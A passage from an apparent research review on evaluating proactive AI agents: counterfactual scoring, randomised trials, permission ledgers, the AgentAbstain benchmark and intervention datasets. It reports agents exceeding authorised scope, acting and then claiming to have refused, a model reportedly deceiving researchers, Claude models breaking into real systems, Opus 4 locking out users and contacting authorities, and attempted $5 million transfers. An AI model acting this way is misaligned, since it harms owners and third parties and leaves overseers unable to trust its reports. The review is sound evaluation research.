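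Repeated alerts cause a further problem. When a real alert leads to treatment, the patient's later measurements change. A recording doesn't change, so every later alert responds to an untreated patient. Testing a proactive agent by replay, meaning on a fixed recording, has the same problem. The agent reminds the owner about the contract at 10:40, but the recording still shows an unsigned contract at 11:00, so the agent reminds them again. In real use, the first reminder might have been enough. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only the first alert for each patient when only recorded data are available. For an agent, the equivalent is to stop scoring a need after the first intervention about it.

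### Branching a simulator

A real day happens only once, so nobody can observe it both with and without the agent's intervention. The three main ways to estimate the missing outcome are to rerun a simulation, to randomise the agent's choices in real use, and to reweight old logs.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. A supervisor model watches a recorded run and sees each irreversible action before it happens. It can replace one action in the run, and it doesn't know whether the run will succeed. The scoring works as follows:

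1. Restore the exact state before the chosen action.
2. Apply the supervisor's replacement and let the original agent continue five times.
3. Restore the state again, apply the agent's original action and let it continue five times.
4. Subtract the success rate in step 3 from the rate in step 2.

Step 3 is a placebo that removes the credit a supervisor would otherwise get when the agent recovers by itself. Agents often recover this way. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

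Two of the five supervisors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, had identical detection results. Each intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and in 3 of the 25 that were heading for success. But DeepSeek's interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 43.5 percentage points, and GPT-6.1 Sol's raised it by 30.6. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain rose to 45.2 points when it was given the whole run afterwards, along with the fact that the run had failed. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

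Intervening in runs that were already succeeding changed their success rate by less than one point on average. The main penalty for these false alarms was the 5 points that Canale and Soulis chose to deduct for each intervention. Rerunning a task can show whether an interruption spoiled the result, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize the interruption itself.

*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) uses branching to train an agent as well as test it. The agent can cut off another model in the middle of a message. In a guessing game, for instance, the guesser can stop the describer once it can guess the word. The method branches the conversation at each possible interruption, simulates the rest, and labels an interruption as good if it shortens the conversation without hurting the result. Llama-8B interrupted too early when prompted to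 decide for itself, which lowered its success rate from 74% to 50% and made conversations longer because it needed more rounds. After training on the labels, its success rate was back at 74%, and its conversations were about a quarter shorter than without interruptions.

A branching test is valid only if the restored state is complete and the simulated people respond as real ones would. Restoration can easily go wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left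 out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence.

A tester who checked only whether the copies matched one another would have missed the error, as would one who compared final grades, which were the same in every case. These runs followed a fixed script with no language model, so they don't show whether such an error would change a real agent's score. Testers can easily check for it by rerunning the unaltered day before removing or inserting anything, and confirming that it matches the original.

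Even after a perfect restoration, one rerun is enough only if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes a single document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that step and attributes any later difference to the missing document. If the agent's choices vary, the tester needs several runs with the document and several without it to separate the effect of the deletion from chance.

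### Inserting help at different times

A tester can give the same help at different points in a task and see how its value changes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did this with answers to questions that an agent could have asked. They used 84 task variants that lacked essential information, such as the goal or the data source, and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. They also ran each task with the full instructions from the start and with the information never supplied. The study covers four models and more than 6,000 runs.

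The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| Information supplied | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input data, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input data, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
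| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal after 70% made no difference. In code repair, a late answer about the goal or the data still clearly beat no answer, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' own summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each figure in the table comes from only about 18 to 28 task-model pairs, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

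How long an answer stays useful seems to depend on both the task and what information is missing. It is therefore better to define the acceptable window by when help stops improving the result than by a fixed number of seconds.

In a separate set of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late for questions about goals. The evidence that these questions came too late is weak, though, because the sessions used tasks from a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point.

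The inserted answers were also always correct and took no one's time, so the results show the most that a question could be worth, before subtracting the effort of answering it. Because the agent already had an assignment, the results are better evidence about when to ask than about whether to start work uninvited.

### Randomising silence

Health researchers use micro-randomised trials with real people to estimate what would have happened if an app had stayed silent. In these trials, the app randomly either sends a message or stays silent at each of many moments. Because the choice is random, moments with and without a message should be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in what follows is the effect of the message.

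One such trial tested notifications in Drink Less, a British app that helps people cut down on alcohol. The app used to send a notification at 11 every morning asking users to fill in their diaries. An earlier study, *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, found that people used the app far more in the hour after the notification. But everyone received it at the same time each day, so the study couldn't separate the notification's effect from a habit of opening the app at that hour. Bell, Garnett and colleagues therefore planned a randomised test, described in *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App* (2020). They moved the notification to the evening, when people may be more likely to drink and have more time for the app.

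*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes a trial with 350 new users of an app for reducing drinking. At 8 pm each day for 30 days, software decided at random whether to send each user a notification, then recorded whether they opened the app within an hour. That gives up to 10,500 randomized decisions. Each person has evenings with and without a notification, so the trial can also show whether the effect changes over the month. However, its main outcome is opening the app, which a notification could increase without reducing anyone's drinking.

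HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more, is closer to a proactive agent because it uses sensors to adapt its suggestions to the moment. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times each user had chosen, the app randomised whether to suggest some activity. It sent nothing when a user was unavailable, for instance because they were already walking, so the results apply only to moments when a suggestion was possible.

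A mail agent could do something similar by withholding a random half of its low-stakes suggestions. On the invented day, of the 16 needs behind the cautious agent's hits, 4 ended badly and 6 would have if it had stayed silent. Telling a rate of 25% from one of 37.5% takes about 430 such moments (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). At 16 hits a day, that takes 27 days with one owner or one day with 27 owners.

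This design measures the value of interventions that the agent would have made anyway. It can't detect misses, because the agent wouldn't have spoken at those moments. Measuring misses requires having the agent also speak at some randomly chosen moments when it would normally stay silent. Most of those moments need no intervention, so this causes some unnecessary interruptions.

### Reweighting old logs

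Developers often want to know how a new policy, or rule for choosing when to act, would have done on data from the old one. If the old agent chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, they can estimate this without another trial. Tang and colleagues give the standard formula for single decisions:

estimated value = average of (new probability of the logged choice ÷ old probability of that choice) × outcome

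Suppose an agent faced 100 similar moments and spoke with a probability of 80%. It spoke 80 times, and 60 of those moments ended well. It stayed silent 20 times, and 10 ended well. The old policy's success rate was 70%. A proposed policy would speak only 20% of the time. Each logged intervention therefore gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and each logged silence a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The new policy's estimated success rate is

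(60 × 0.25 + 10 × 4) ÷ 100 = 55%

Tang and colleagues state several assumptions that the method depends on. The old agent must have had some chance of making every choice that the new one might make. If it spoke only when its estimate of need passed 50%, and always did so then, the log contains no cases of silence above that level or of speaking below it, and weighting cannot make up for the missing cases. The log must also include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the old agent spoke more often when the owner sounded worried, and the log leaves out tone of voice, the estimate will mix the effect of speaking with the effect of whatever caused the worry.

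Estimates can also be unstable. In the example, 20 silent moments count as much as 80, so a few lucky outcomes could shift the result a lot. The problem grows when one choice affects the next, because the weights for successive choices multiply. A logged day with five silences in a row would get a weight of 4⁵, or 1,024, and could outweigh the rest of the data. Tang and colleagues describe estimators that reduce this problem, partly by weighting each outcome only by the choices before it and partly by modelling the outcomes. Logs still seem best suited to comparing policies that differ only slightly.

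### Mistaken silence corrects itself slowly

Selective feedback, where an agent gets no response when it stays silent, is a bigger problem if the agent keeps learning. Suppose an owner dismisses two reminders about unpaid invoices during a busy week. The agent concludes that such reminders are unwelcome and stops giving them, so it gets no further evidence about whether the owner wants them. The owner may lose money on a forgotten invoice months later, but nothing in the agent's record connects the loss to the missing reminder.

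The opposite mistake is easier to correct. An agent that wrongly believes the owner wants invoice reminders will send more of them, and the owner will keep dismissing them. An agent that learns only from responses therefore tends to correct excessive interventions but not excessive silence. As it does, its measured acceptance rate will rise, which could look like progress.

The remedy is the same random variation that a micro-randomised trial needs. If the agent still gives an invoice reminder on a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, it can find out whether the owner's preferences have changed. If it also records the probabilities, the log can be used for reweighting. Tang and colleagues accept such exploration only where ethics and safety permit, so for a risky intervention the agent may have to ask the owner directly what it should have raised.

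### Cost, ethics and effects that carry over

Measuring effects takes a lot of computation. Canale and Soulis's method reruns the rest of the day ten times for each moment, five times per branch. Scoring the cautious agent's 65 interventions and 4 misses would take 690 reruns, and scoring all 1,000 moments would take 10,000. Five runs per branch are also too few to judge a single intervention. If the true success rate is 50% in both branches, the measured difference will often be 20 or 40 points by chance. Testers can reduce the number of reruns by sampling moments at random and reporting averages, but then they can't tell which individual interventions were mistakes.

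Randomised trials raise the question of whether it is right to withhold help. Tang and colleagues would allow them where there is real doubt about which choice is better, with ethical approval and safety limits. A trial could randomly withhold suggestions to take a walk, but few people would accept one that randomly withheld warnings that a payment is about to go to a fraudster. Testers therefore mostly have to rely on simulations for the moments when mistakes matter most. Trials can also affect people who haven't agreed to them, such as a client left waiting for a contract because the owner agreed to miss some reminders.

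The hardest technical problem is that interventions affect one another. Suppose the agent reminds the owner about the contract at 10:40 and again at 11:00, and either reminder would have been enough. Removing just one changes nothing, because the other still works, so each scores zero even though together they saved the contract. A tester should therefore also remove all the interventions about one need together, just as several missed moments for one need count as a single loss.

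Needless interruptions can also have a lasting effect if they lead the owner to ignore later warnings. In a trial that randomises single moments, the silent moments still come from people who received earlier messages, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved with no messages. If notifications gradually lead people to ignore the app, that harm affects both the silent moments and those with messages. Randomising whole days or weeks, with the agent on or off, would capture more of this harm but give far fewer comparisons.

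Longer studies help show whether an effect fades. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a second HeartSteps trial, which randomised suggestions to each participant for a year. Research on proactive agents seems to have nothing similar yet. None of the 13 datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare in detail in their survey follows individual people's outcomes over the long term.

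Critics can also object that outcomes depend on luck and on other people. An agent may give a sensible reminder that the owner ignores, or send a needless message that happens to prompt a valuable phone call. Averaging over many reruns or moments evens out luck, but it doesn't correct for an owner who ignores good advice. On the causal view, this needs no correction, because a reminder the owner always ignores does them no good. A developer who wants to know whether the agent recognised the need would still need its detection scores.

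The score also depends on what the tester counts as an outcome. An agent that found the missing contract by opening a private folder without asking would score very well, because the client got the contract on time. The score would drop only if the tester had decided beforehand to count the intrusion as a loss, and even then a valuable enough contract would outweigh it.

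## The case for putting permission first

An agent that finds a missing contract by opening a private folder without asking can do well on every measure discussed so far. It still fails on the fifth view, because the owner never gave it access to that folder.

Supporters of this view argue that people are entitled to decide who reads their mail, spends their money and speaks for them, and that a good result doesn't cancel that entitlement. A house guest who reads the host's diary has done something wrong even if the diary contains a phone number that everyone was looking for. Supporters also argue that if an agent may override its limits whenever the benefit is large enough, it has to estimate the benefit itself, often from a few emails. Its estimate is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, where drastic action is also most likely to look worthwhile.

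### Costs and constraints

Enough benefit can outweigh a cost. A constraint removes an action from the choices before anyone compares benefits.

Suppose an agent notices an overdue bill and could pay it from its owner's account. Paying now avoids a $200 late fee, but there is a 0.5% chance that the bill is fraudulent and the owner loses $5,000. The average gain is 0.995 × $200 − 0.005 × $5,000 = $174, so a test that puts a price on each outcome would reward the payment. A $100 penalty for acting without permission wouldn't change that. A $1,000 penalty would, but the test would still reward an unauthorised payment that avoided a $2,000 fee. If permission is a constraint instead, the agent may not pay without it, however large the fee. The owner often loses little under this rule, because a reminder might avoid the same fee.

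Tang and colleagues build two constraints into their model of a proactive agent. An action a is admissible only if

the permission ledger allows a, and P(loss from a > H) ≤ ε

Here H is the level of loss that counts as severe, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose H is $1,000 and ε is 0.1%. The 0.5% chance of losing $5,000 then rules out paying the bill even if the owner has authorised the agent to pay bills.

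### Why past acceptance is not permission

The ledger records what the owner has authorised. Each entry specifies what the agent may act on, for what purpose, which actions it may take and until when. For example, an entry might allow it to email invoices to existing clients until the end of December. Tang and colleagues keep the ledger separate from the agent's beliefs about what its owner would probably allow. Any new evidence can change those beliefs, but the ledger changes only when the system verifies that the owner has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it.

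Suppose the owner has approved 20 invoices in a row, each within seconds. The agent can reasonably predict that the owner will approve the next one, but it still has to ask, because the owner approved only those 20 and expected to see the next one before it went out. If acceptance counted as permission, an agent could also widen its own powers by proposing things that are easy to accept. Even a remark like "I wish these would just send themselves" isn't permission until the owner has confirmed what it covers.

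An owner who is tired of approving invoices can grant a standing permission. Tang and colleagues recommend separate permission levels for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting outsiders and making irreversible commitments, so permission to draft an invoice doesn't include permission to send it.

A tester can write a ledger for each scenario and check the agent's log against it without judging whether an action was useful. But real permissions are vague. "Handle my invoices" may or may not cover sending a final demand to an old friend. When an agent's authorisation is unknown, Tang and colleagues let it ask for permission but not act on the outside world. A test that follows them should therefore treat asking as correct in vague cases, but also count the questions, since an agent that asks for confirmation at every step is tiresome.

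### AgentAbstain: testing action and restraint together

An agent that does nothing never exceeds its permissions, so a test of restraint also needs cases where the agent should act. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools, which makes acting wrong in one of them. In one example, the user asks the agent to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should hold back, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

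An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and, on the second, refuses or asks for clarification. Software checks whether the agent used any tool that makes the change in question, and a language model judges its final message. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes at most q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

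The table shows results for three of the 17 models, along with the average for all of them.

| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have nearly identical paired scores but opposite weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Skill at a task didn't predict restraint. If the two abilities were unrelated, the average model would pass about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of the pairs, close to the actual 46%.

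Two findings are particularly worrying if permission is meant to work as a constraint. First, the models were no more careful when a task would change something. The judge classified 63% of responses as refusals on tasks that involved a change and 62% on tasks that only asked for information. Second, when the reason to stop emerged partway through a task, 74% of the runs that failed to hold back had already received that information from a tool, so better detection alone wouldn't fix them.

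The runs that should have ended in restraint also failed in different ways:

- In 19.7%, the agent neither held back nor objected.
- In 17.8%, it took no forbidden action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused.

The last kind is rare, but it is the most dangerous because the user has no reason to check for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved a change.

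Every task in AgentAbstain begins with an explicit request, so it doesn't test whether an agent can judge when to start unprompted. The agent already has a reason to act and has to notice a reason not to. AgentAbstain counts stopping without a word as a failure because the user is waiting for an answer, but an agent watching an open stream, such as a mailbox, has no request to answer and would usually be right to stay silent. Most of the cases also involve missing or contradictory information or broken tools, not permission. The category closest to permission is high-stakes actions, where paired scores ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%.

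The paired design would transfer well, though. A tester could show an agent the same mailbox twice, with the same forgotten invoice, and change only the ledger. In one version the owner's permission to send invoices is still valid, and in the other it expired yesterday. An agent that respects permission should send the invoice in the first version and ask before sending it in the second.

### What AI companies report about overreach

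OpenAI tests whether its models stay within the scope the user authorised. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company says GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do so than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says preparing the model for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before its planned release in October 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels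 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays press reports that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI seems to have treated overreach much like a constraint here, since greater capability didn't make up for it. But "worse than its predecessor" doesn't show how often overreach occurred. It would be true if overreach rose from 1 to 2 runs in 10,000, or from 10% to 20% of runs. To judge the risk, readers need the number of runs, the share with a violation, and what the test counted as authorised.

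It makes sense to test scope and honest reporting together, because an owner can't undo an unauthorised action they don't know about. The evidence should come from logs, not the model's own account. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses a recent wave of complaints that Claude silently sabotages people's projects, and warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A well-meant but unrequested change can look like sabotage, and the agent's explanation afterwards doesn't settle which it was.

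Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models that puts permission first, THE Journal reported in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A test could use the draft as a standard, but it isn't evidence of how any model behaves, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

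Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were following an assignment, so the incidents aren't examples of unprompted action. They do show why Tang and colleagues keep permission separate from belief, since a model's sincere belief that a system is simulated doesn't mean that the system's owner has agreed to the intrusion.

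### Reporting wrongdoing

The permission view is hardest to defend when an agent finds evidence of a serious crime while doing something else. Contacting the authorities may save lives, even though it is unrequested, hard to reverse, and against the wishes of the person who runs the agent.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how Opus 4 behaved in test scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave it access to tools and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one scenario, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about falsified data from a drug trial. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful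 with such instructions.

Later in 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model plays the people in a scenario and another grades the model under test. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. They may have been responding more to how the story was told than to actual harm. How readily they reported also depended on how much freedom the scenario gave them and whether the company's leaders were involved.

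False reports matter a great deal because real crimes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 companies are committing serious fraud, and an agent reports 90% of the guilty companies and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will correctly report 9 companies and falsely report about 100. Each false report could start an investigation or ruin someone's reputation, and the agent can't interview witnesses or check whether a document is a draft, a joke or a test.

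Critics of the permission view can answer that the owner isn't the only person whose consent matters. Patients who take a drug approved on false data never agreed to the risk. It also seems perverse to require an agent to get permission from the person committing the fraud. These are good reasons to give the agent a way to report fraud, but they don't show that it should decide alone whom to contact. An organisation could, for example, authorise the agent in advance to contact a compliance officer who is independent of the person using it.

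A test of this behaviour should therefore record whether the agent keeps helping with the fraud, refuses without explanation, tells the user its concern, uses an authorised channel, or goes to the police, and not just whether it contacts an outsider. The test should also include innocent scenarios that look suspicious. Otherwise it will measure only how readily the agent reports, not how well it judges when to report.

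### When silence is the worse failure

An agent that notices a serious danger and says nothing has also failed. Suppose an agent that is only allowed to manage a calendar reads in an appointment note that its owner will take ten times the usual dose of a medicine tonight. Changing the prescription would be a clear overreach, but saying nothing because health is outside its remit would be far worse than sending an unwelcome message. A test that counts only unauthorised actions would give the silent agent a perfect score.

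Tang and colleagues' formula can accommodate this objection. Silence is always permitted, but the limit on severe loss applies to it as to every other action. If the tester counts harm that the agent could have prevented, and the chance of a severe overdose is above ε, silence is inadmissible. The agent must then choose among the permitted ways of speaking up. If there are none, it has no admissible choice, which suggests that the owner or developer should have authorised at least a warning.

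Alerting the user is usually enough. It informs them and leaves the decision to them, so it avoids most of the conflict between preventing harm and respecting permission. Asking for permission does the same when the agent could do something useful itself.

These options don't work when the owner is unconscious or can't be reached in time. They can also backfire when the owner is the wrongdoer, because a warning gives the owner a chance to destroy evidence. The owner can settle some of these cases in advance, for example by allowing the agent to phone a named relative in a medical emergency. If the agent is allowed but not required to call, the call is still an unprompted action, so a test can score the agent's judgment about when to call.

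Supporters of putting permission first can accept all of this, provided that the test reports dangerous silences separately from unauthorised actions.

### Counting rare, grave errors

Tang and colleagues recommend reporting both how often violations happen and how severe they are. A severity-weighted rate does this by giving each kind of violation a weight:

severity-weighted rate = sum of (number of violations × severity) ÷ number of trials

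Suppose two agents each go through 10,000 trials that give them an incentive to exceed their permissions. The tester assigns a severity of 1 to looking at a private folder without authorisation and 100 to making an unauthorised payment.

| Per 10,000 trials | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised looks | 40 | 5 |
| Unauthorised payments | 0 | 1 |
| All violations | 40 | 6 |
| Severity-weighted total | 40 | 105 |
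| Severity-weighted total, with payments at their 95% upper bound | 340 | 479 |

The second agent has far fewer violations but a higher weighted total. Because any single total lets small violations offset grave ones, the tester should also report the number of payments.

The last row allows for luck. The first agent made no unauthorised payments, but that doesn't mean it never would. If its true rate is r, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

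(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, this gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no payments in 10,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. One payment raises the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. The second agent's higher weighted total therefore depends on a single payment, which could easily be chance.

Under this rule, strong claims of safety require many trials. To show that unauthorised payments happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without one. A test with none in 1,000 trials is still consistent with up to 3,000 unauthorised payments a day if a million people each give the agent one such opportunity daily. The rule also limits what an agent can infer from 20 approved invoices. If each approval were an independent trial, the owner might still reject up to about 14% of future invoices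 (3/n is slightly too high when n is this small).

The trials must also be independent. Running each of 20 scenarios 50 times gives 1,000 trials, but if an agent nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, those trials provide little more information than 20 would. The upper bound is then close to 14%, not 0.3%. Testers learn more from adding new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

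The bound also assumes that the tester notices every violation. If a search finds only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × s), or 4/n for a search that finds three-quarters. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first pass to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

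Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but that rate is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has the chance to break into a real system. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The first 141,000 transcripts contained three of the incidents, a rate of about 1 in 47,000, which is over two thousand times higher. The incidents also weren't independent, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and had the same underlying cause. After these and other incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

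Testers can learn more from each trial by counting attempts as well as completed violations. In *AgentAbstain*, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money, so a check of the final balance would have missed the attempts.

Testers can also concentrate on the situations where violations are likely. Suppose an agent comes across an unlocked password file once in 10,000 days of use, and uses it without permission 10% of the time. That is one violation in 100,000 days, which ordinary testing would almost never catch. Testers could measure the 10% rate fairly well by running a few hundred trials with such a file. They would then have to estimate from real use how often agents come across such files, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

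## What existing datasets label as the right moment

Hit rates, false-alarm rates and the weights given to them all depend on labels that mark when there was a need. The invented working day has 20 needs by assumption. Researchers who build a real dataset must choose a source for the labels, and that choice affects what a good score means.

The seven datasets in the table cover most of the options. Three come from work on computer use. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, the oldest of the seven. *ProAgentBench* uses longer logs of people at their computers, and *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of phone and desktop screens. The other four cover conversation and video. The agent in *ProEvent* reads a person's chat messages. LatentNeeds-Bench, from *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses transcripts of speech, and ProVoice-Bench,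 from *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), is for voice assistants. ESTP-Bench, from *Eyes Wide Open* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses first-person video. The table leaves out PROBE and π-Bench because they have no moments when the agent should stay quiet.

| Dataset | Source | Unit of decision | Who or what decides that there was a need | Quiet moments | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
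| ProactiveBench | Computer activity: 6,790 synthetic training events, 233 real test events | One event, such as opening a browser tab | A model trained on annotators' verdicts | Depends on what the agent offers | F1 |
| *ProAgentBench* | Over 500 hours of computer logs | One stretch of work in one application | A vision model that looks for use of an AI model | 75% of the log, about 50% of the test | Accuracy, F1 |
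| *ProEvent* | Synthetic chats | All messages in a fixed time window | The authors' scheduling script | Windows in which no plan changes | Separate rates for false detections and missed needs |
| PIRA-Bench | 100 screen recordings | A whole recording | At least two of three annotators | Some whole recordings | F1 × a penalty for invented needs |
| LatentNeeds-Bench | 100 real conversations | One turn of speech | The people concerned, or others who know the field | 58% | Balanced accuracy |
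| ESTP-Bench | 890 first-person videos | A time interval | Annotators, from what is visible | Time outside the valid intervals | An F1 that includes quality and timing |
| ProVoice-Bench | 1,182 synthetic audio samples | One sample | The authors' script | About 50% | Hit rate, false-alarm rate, accuracy |

### Needs written into a script

In *ProEvent*, the agent keeps a user's timetable up to date from chat messages. The authors built the test in this order:

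1. A script invents an event, such as a hike, and changes it step by step. The time might move, or someone might cancel.
2. A language model writes a chat in which people agree on those changes.
3. The authors add irrelevant messages, unrelated chats and plans that come to nothing.
4. They merge several chats and cut them into fixed time windows. If the script's timetable changes during a window, the agent should insert, update or delete an entry. Otherwise it should do nothing.

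Because the script comes first, every window has a definite answer, which allows two separate error rates. The false detection rate is the share of quiet windows in which the agent changed something. The missed need rate is the share of windows needing a change in which it did nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false detection rate of 96.5% and a missed need rate of 21.9%. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate of any model, at 24.0%, while people made no false detections and missed 1.6% of needs. When a prompt made DeepSeek-V3.2 first reason about whether to act, its false detection rate fell to 26.5% according to the results table, but 40.8% according to the text.

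With a prompt that encouraged it to be proactive, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 1.4% of needs but acted in 96.9% of quiet windows. Neither rate depends on which action the agent took. If a hike moves to Sunday and the agent responds by deleting a dentist's appointment, the need does not count as missed. The evaluation therefore also checks the timetable itself. GPT-5.1 got 26.7% of timetables completely right, and people got 90.5%.

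The label records the researchers' judgment of what a good assistant would do. That judgment is usually uncontroversial, but some cases are debatable. For example, when friends have agreed on a day but not a time, the script says that the agent should already add the event. An agent that waits for the time is marked as having missed a need, though some people would prefer it to wait. The researchers checked that the chats match the script, and two annotators agreed on every case that the automatic check had flagged. These checks show only that the answer follows from the chat, not that the user would want the change at that point. The agent also has a standing job of maintaining the timetable, so the test is closer to carrying out a broad preset rule than to deciding whether to offer help at all.

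ProVoice-Bench is built similarly. Language models generate the contents of someone's phone and a conversation, and speech software reads the script aloud, with echo and background noise added. Half the samples contain a cue that calls for the assistant to speak. In two of the four tasks, the user has told the assistant what to listen for, such as a topic or an alarm, so only the other two test unprompted action as defined so far. The difference between the two kinds of task matters a great deal for Qwen3-Omni, which, when it reasoned before answering, had the lowest overall false-alarm rate of the seven model versions.

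| Task | Did the user set the trigger? | Cues caught | Quiet samples in which it spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a statement that contradicts the user's phone | No | 73.7% | 6.1% |
| Offer help that the conversation implies | No | 57.8% | 2.8% |
| Listen for a topic | Yes | 92.0% | 25.6% |
| Listen for a sound | Yes | 92.0% | 68.0% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 16.9% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 16.9%, six times the rate for offering implied help and a quarter of the rate for sounds. For unprompted action, the relevant rates are in the first two rows.

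### A model in place of the user

ProactiveBench replaces the user with a trained model. Lu and colleagues recorded people's keyboard and mouse use, web pages and other activity, and used a language model to turn the records into short descriptions, such as "The user opens a new browser tab". They kept 233 real events for testing. For training, they had GPT-4o invent more scenarios in coding, writing and daily life, which yielded 6,790 events.

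Lu and colleagues had nine language models propose help at each event in a set, then showed five of the proposals to three annotators to find out which offers people would accept. The annotators could accept a proposal, reject it, or reject all five because nothing in the events called for help. Lu and colleagues then trained a small model, which they call a reward model, to imitate the majority verdicts, and they use it to judge every agent on the benchmark.

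They checked the reward model on 120 annotated cases. The published percentages imply 30 cases of each kind:

| The annotators' verdict | Reward model agreed | GPT-4o agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's offer was welcome | 30 | 30 |
| The agent offered help that nobody needed | 30 | 0 |
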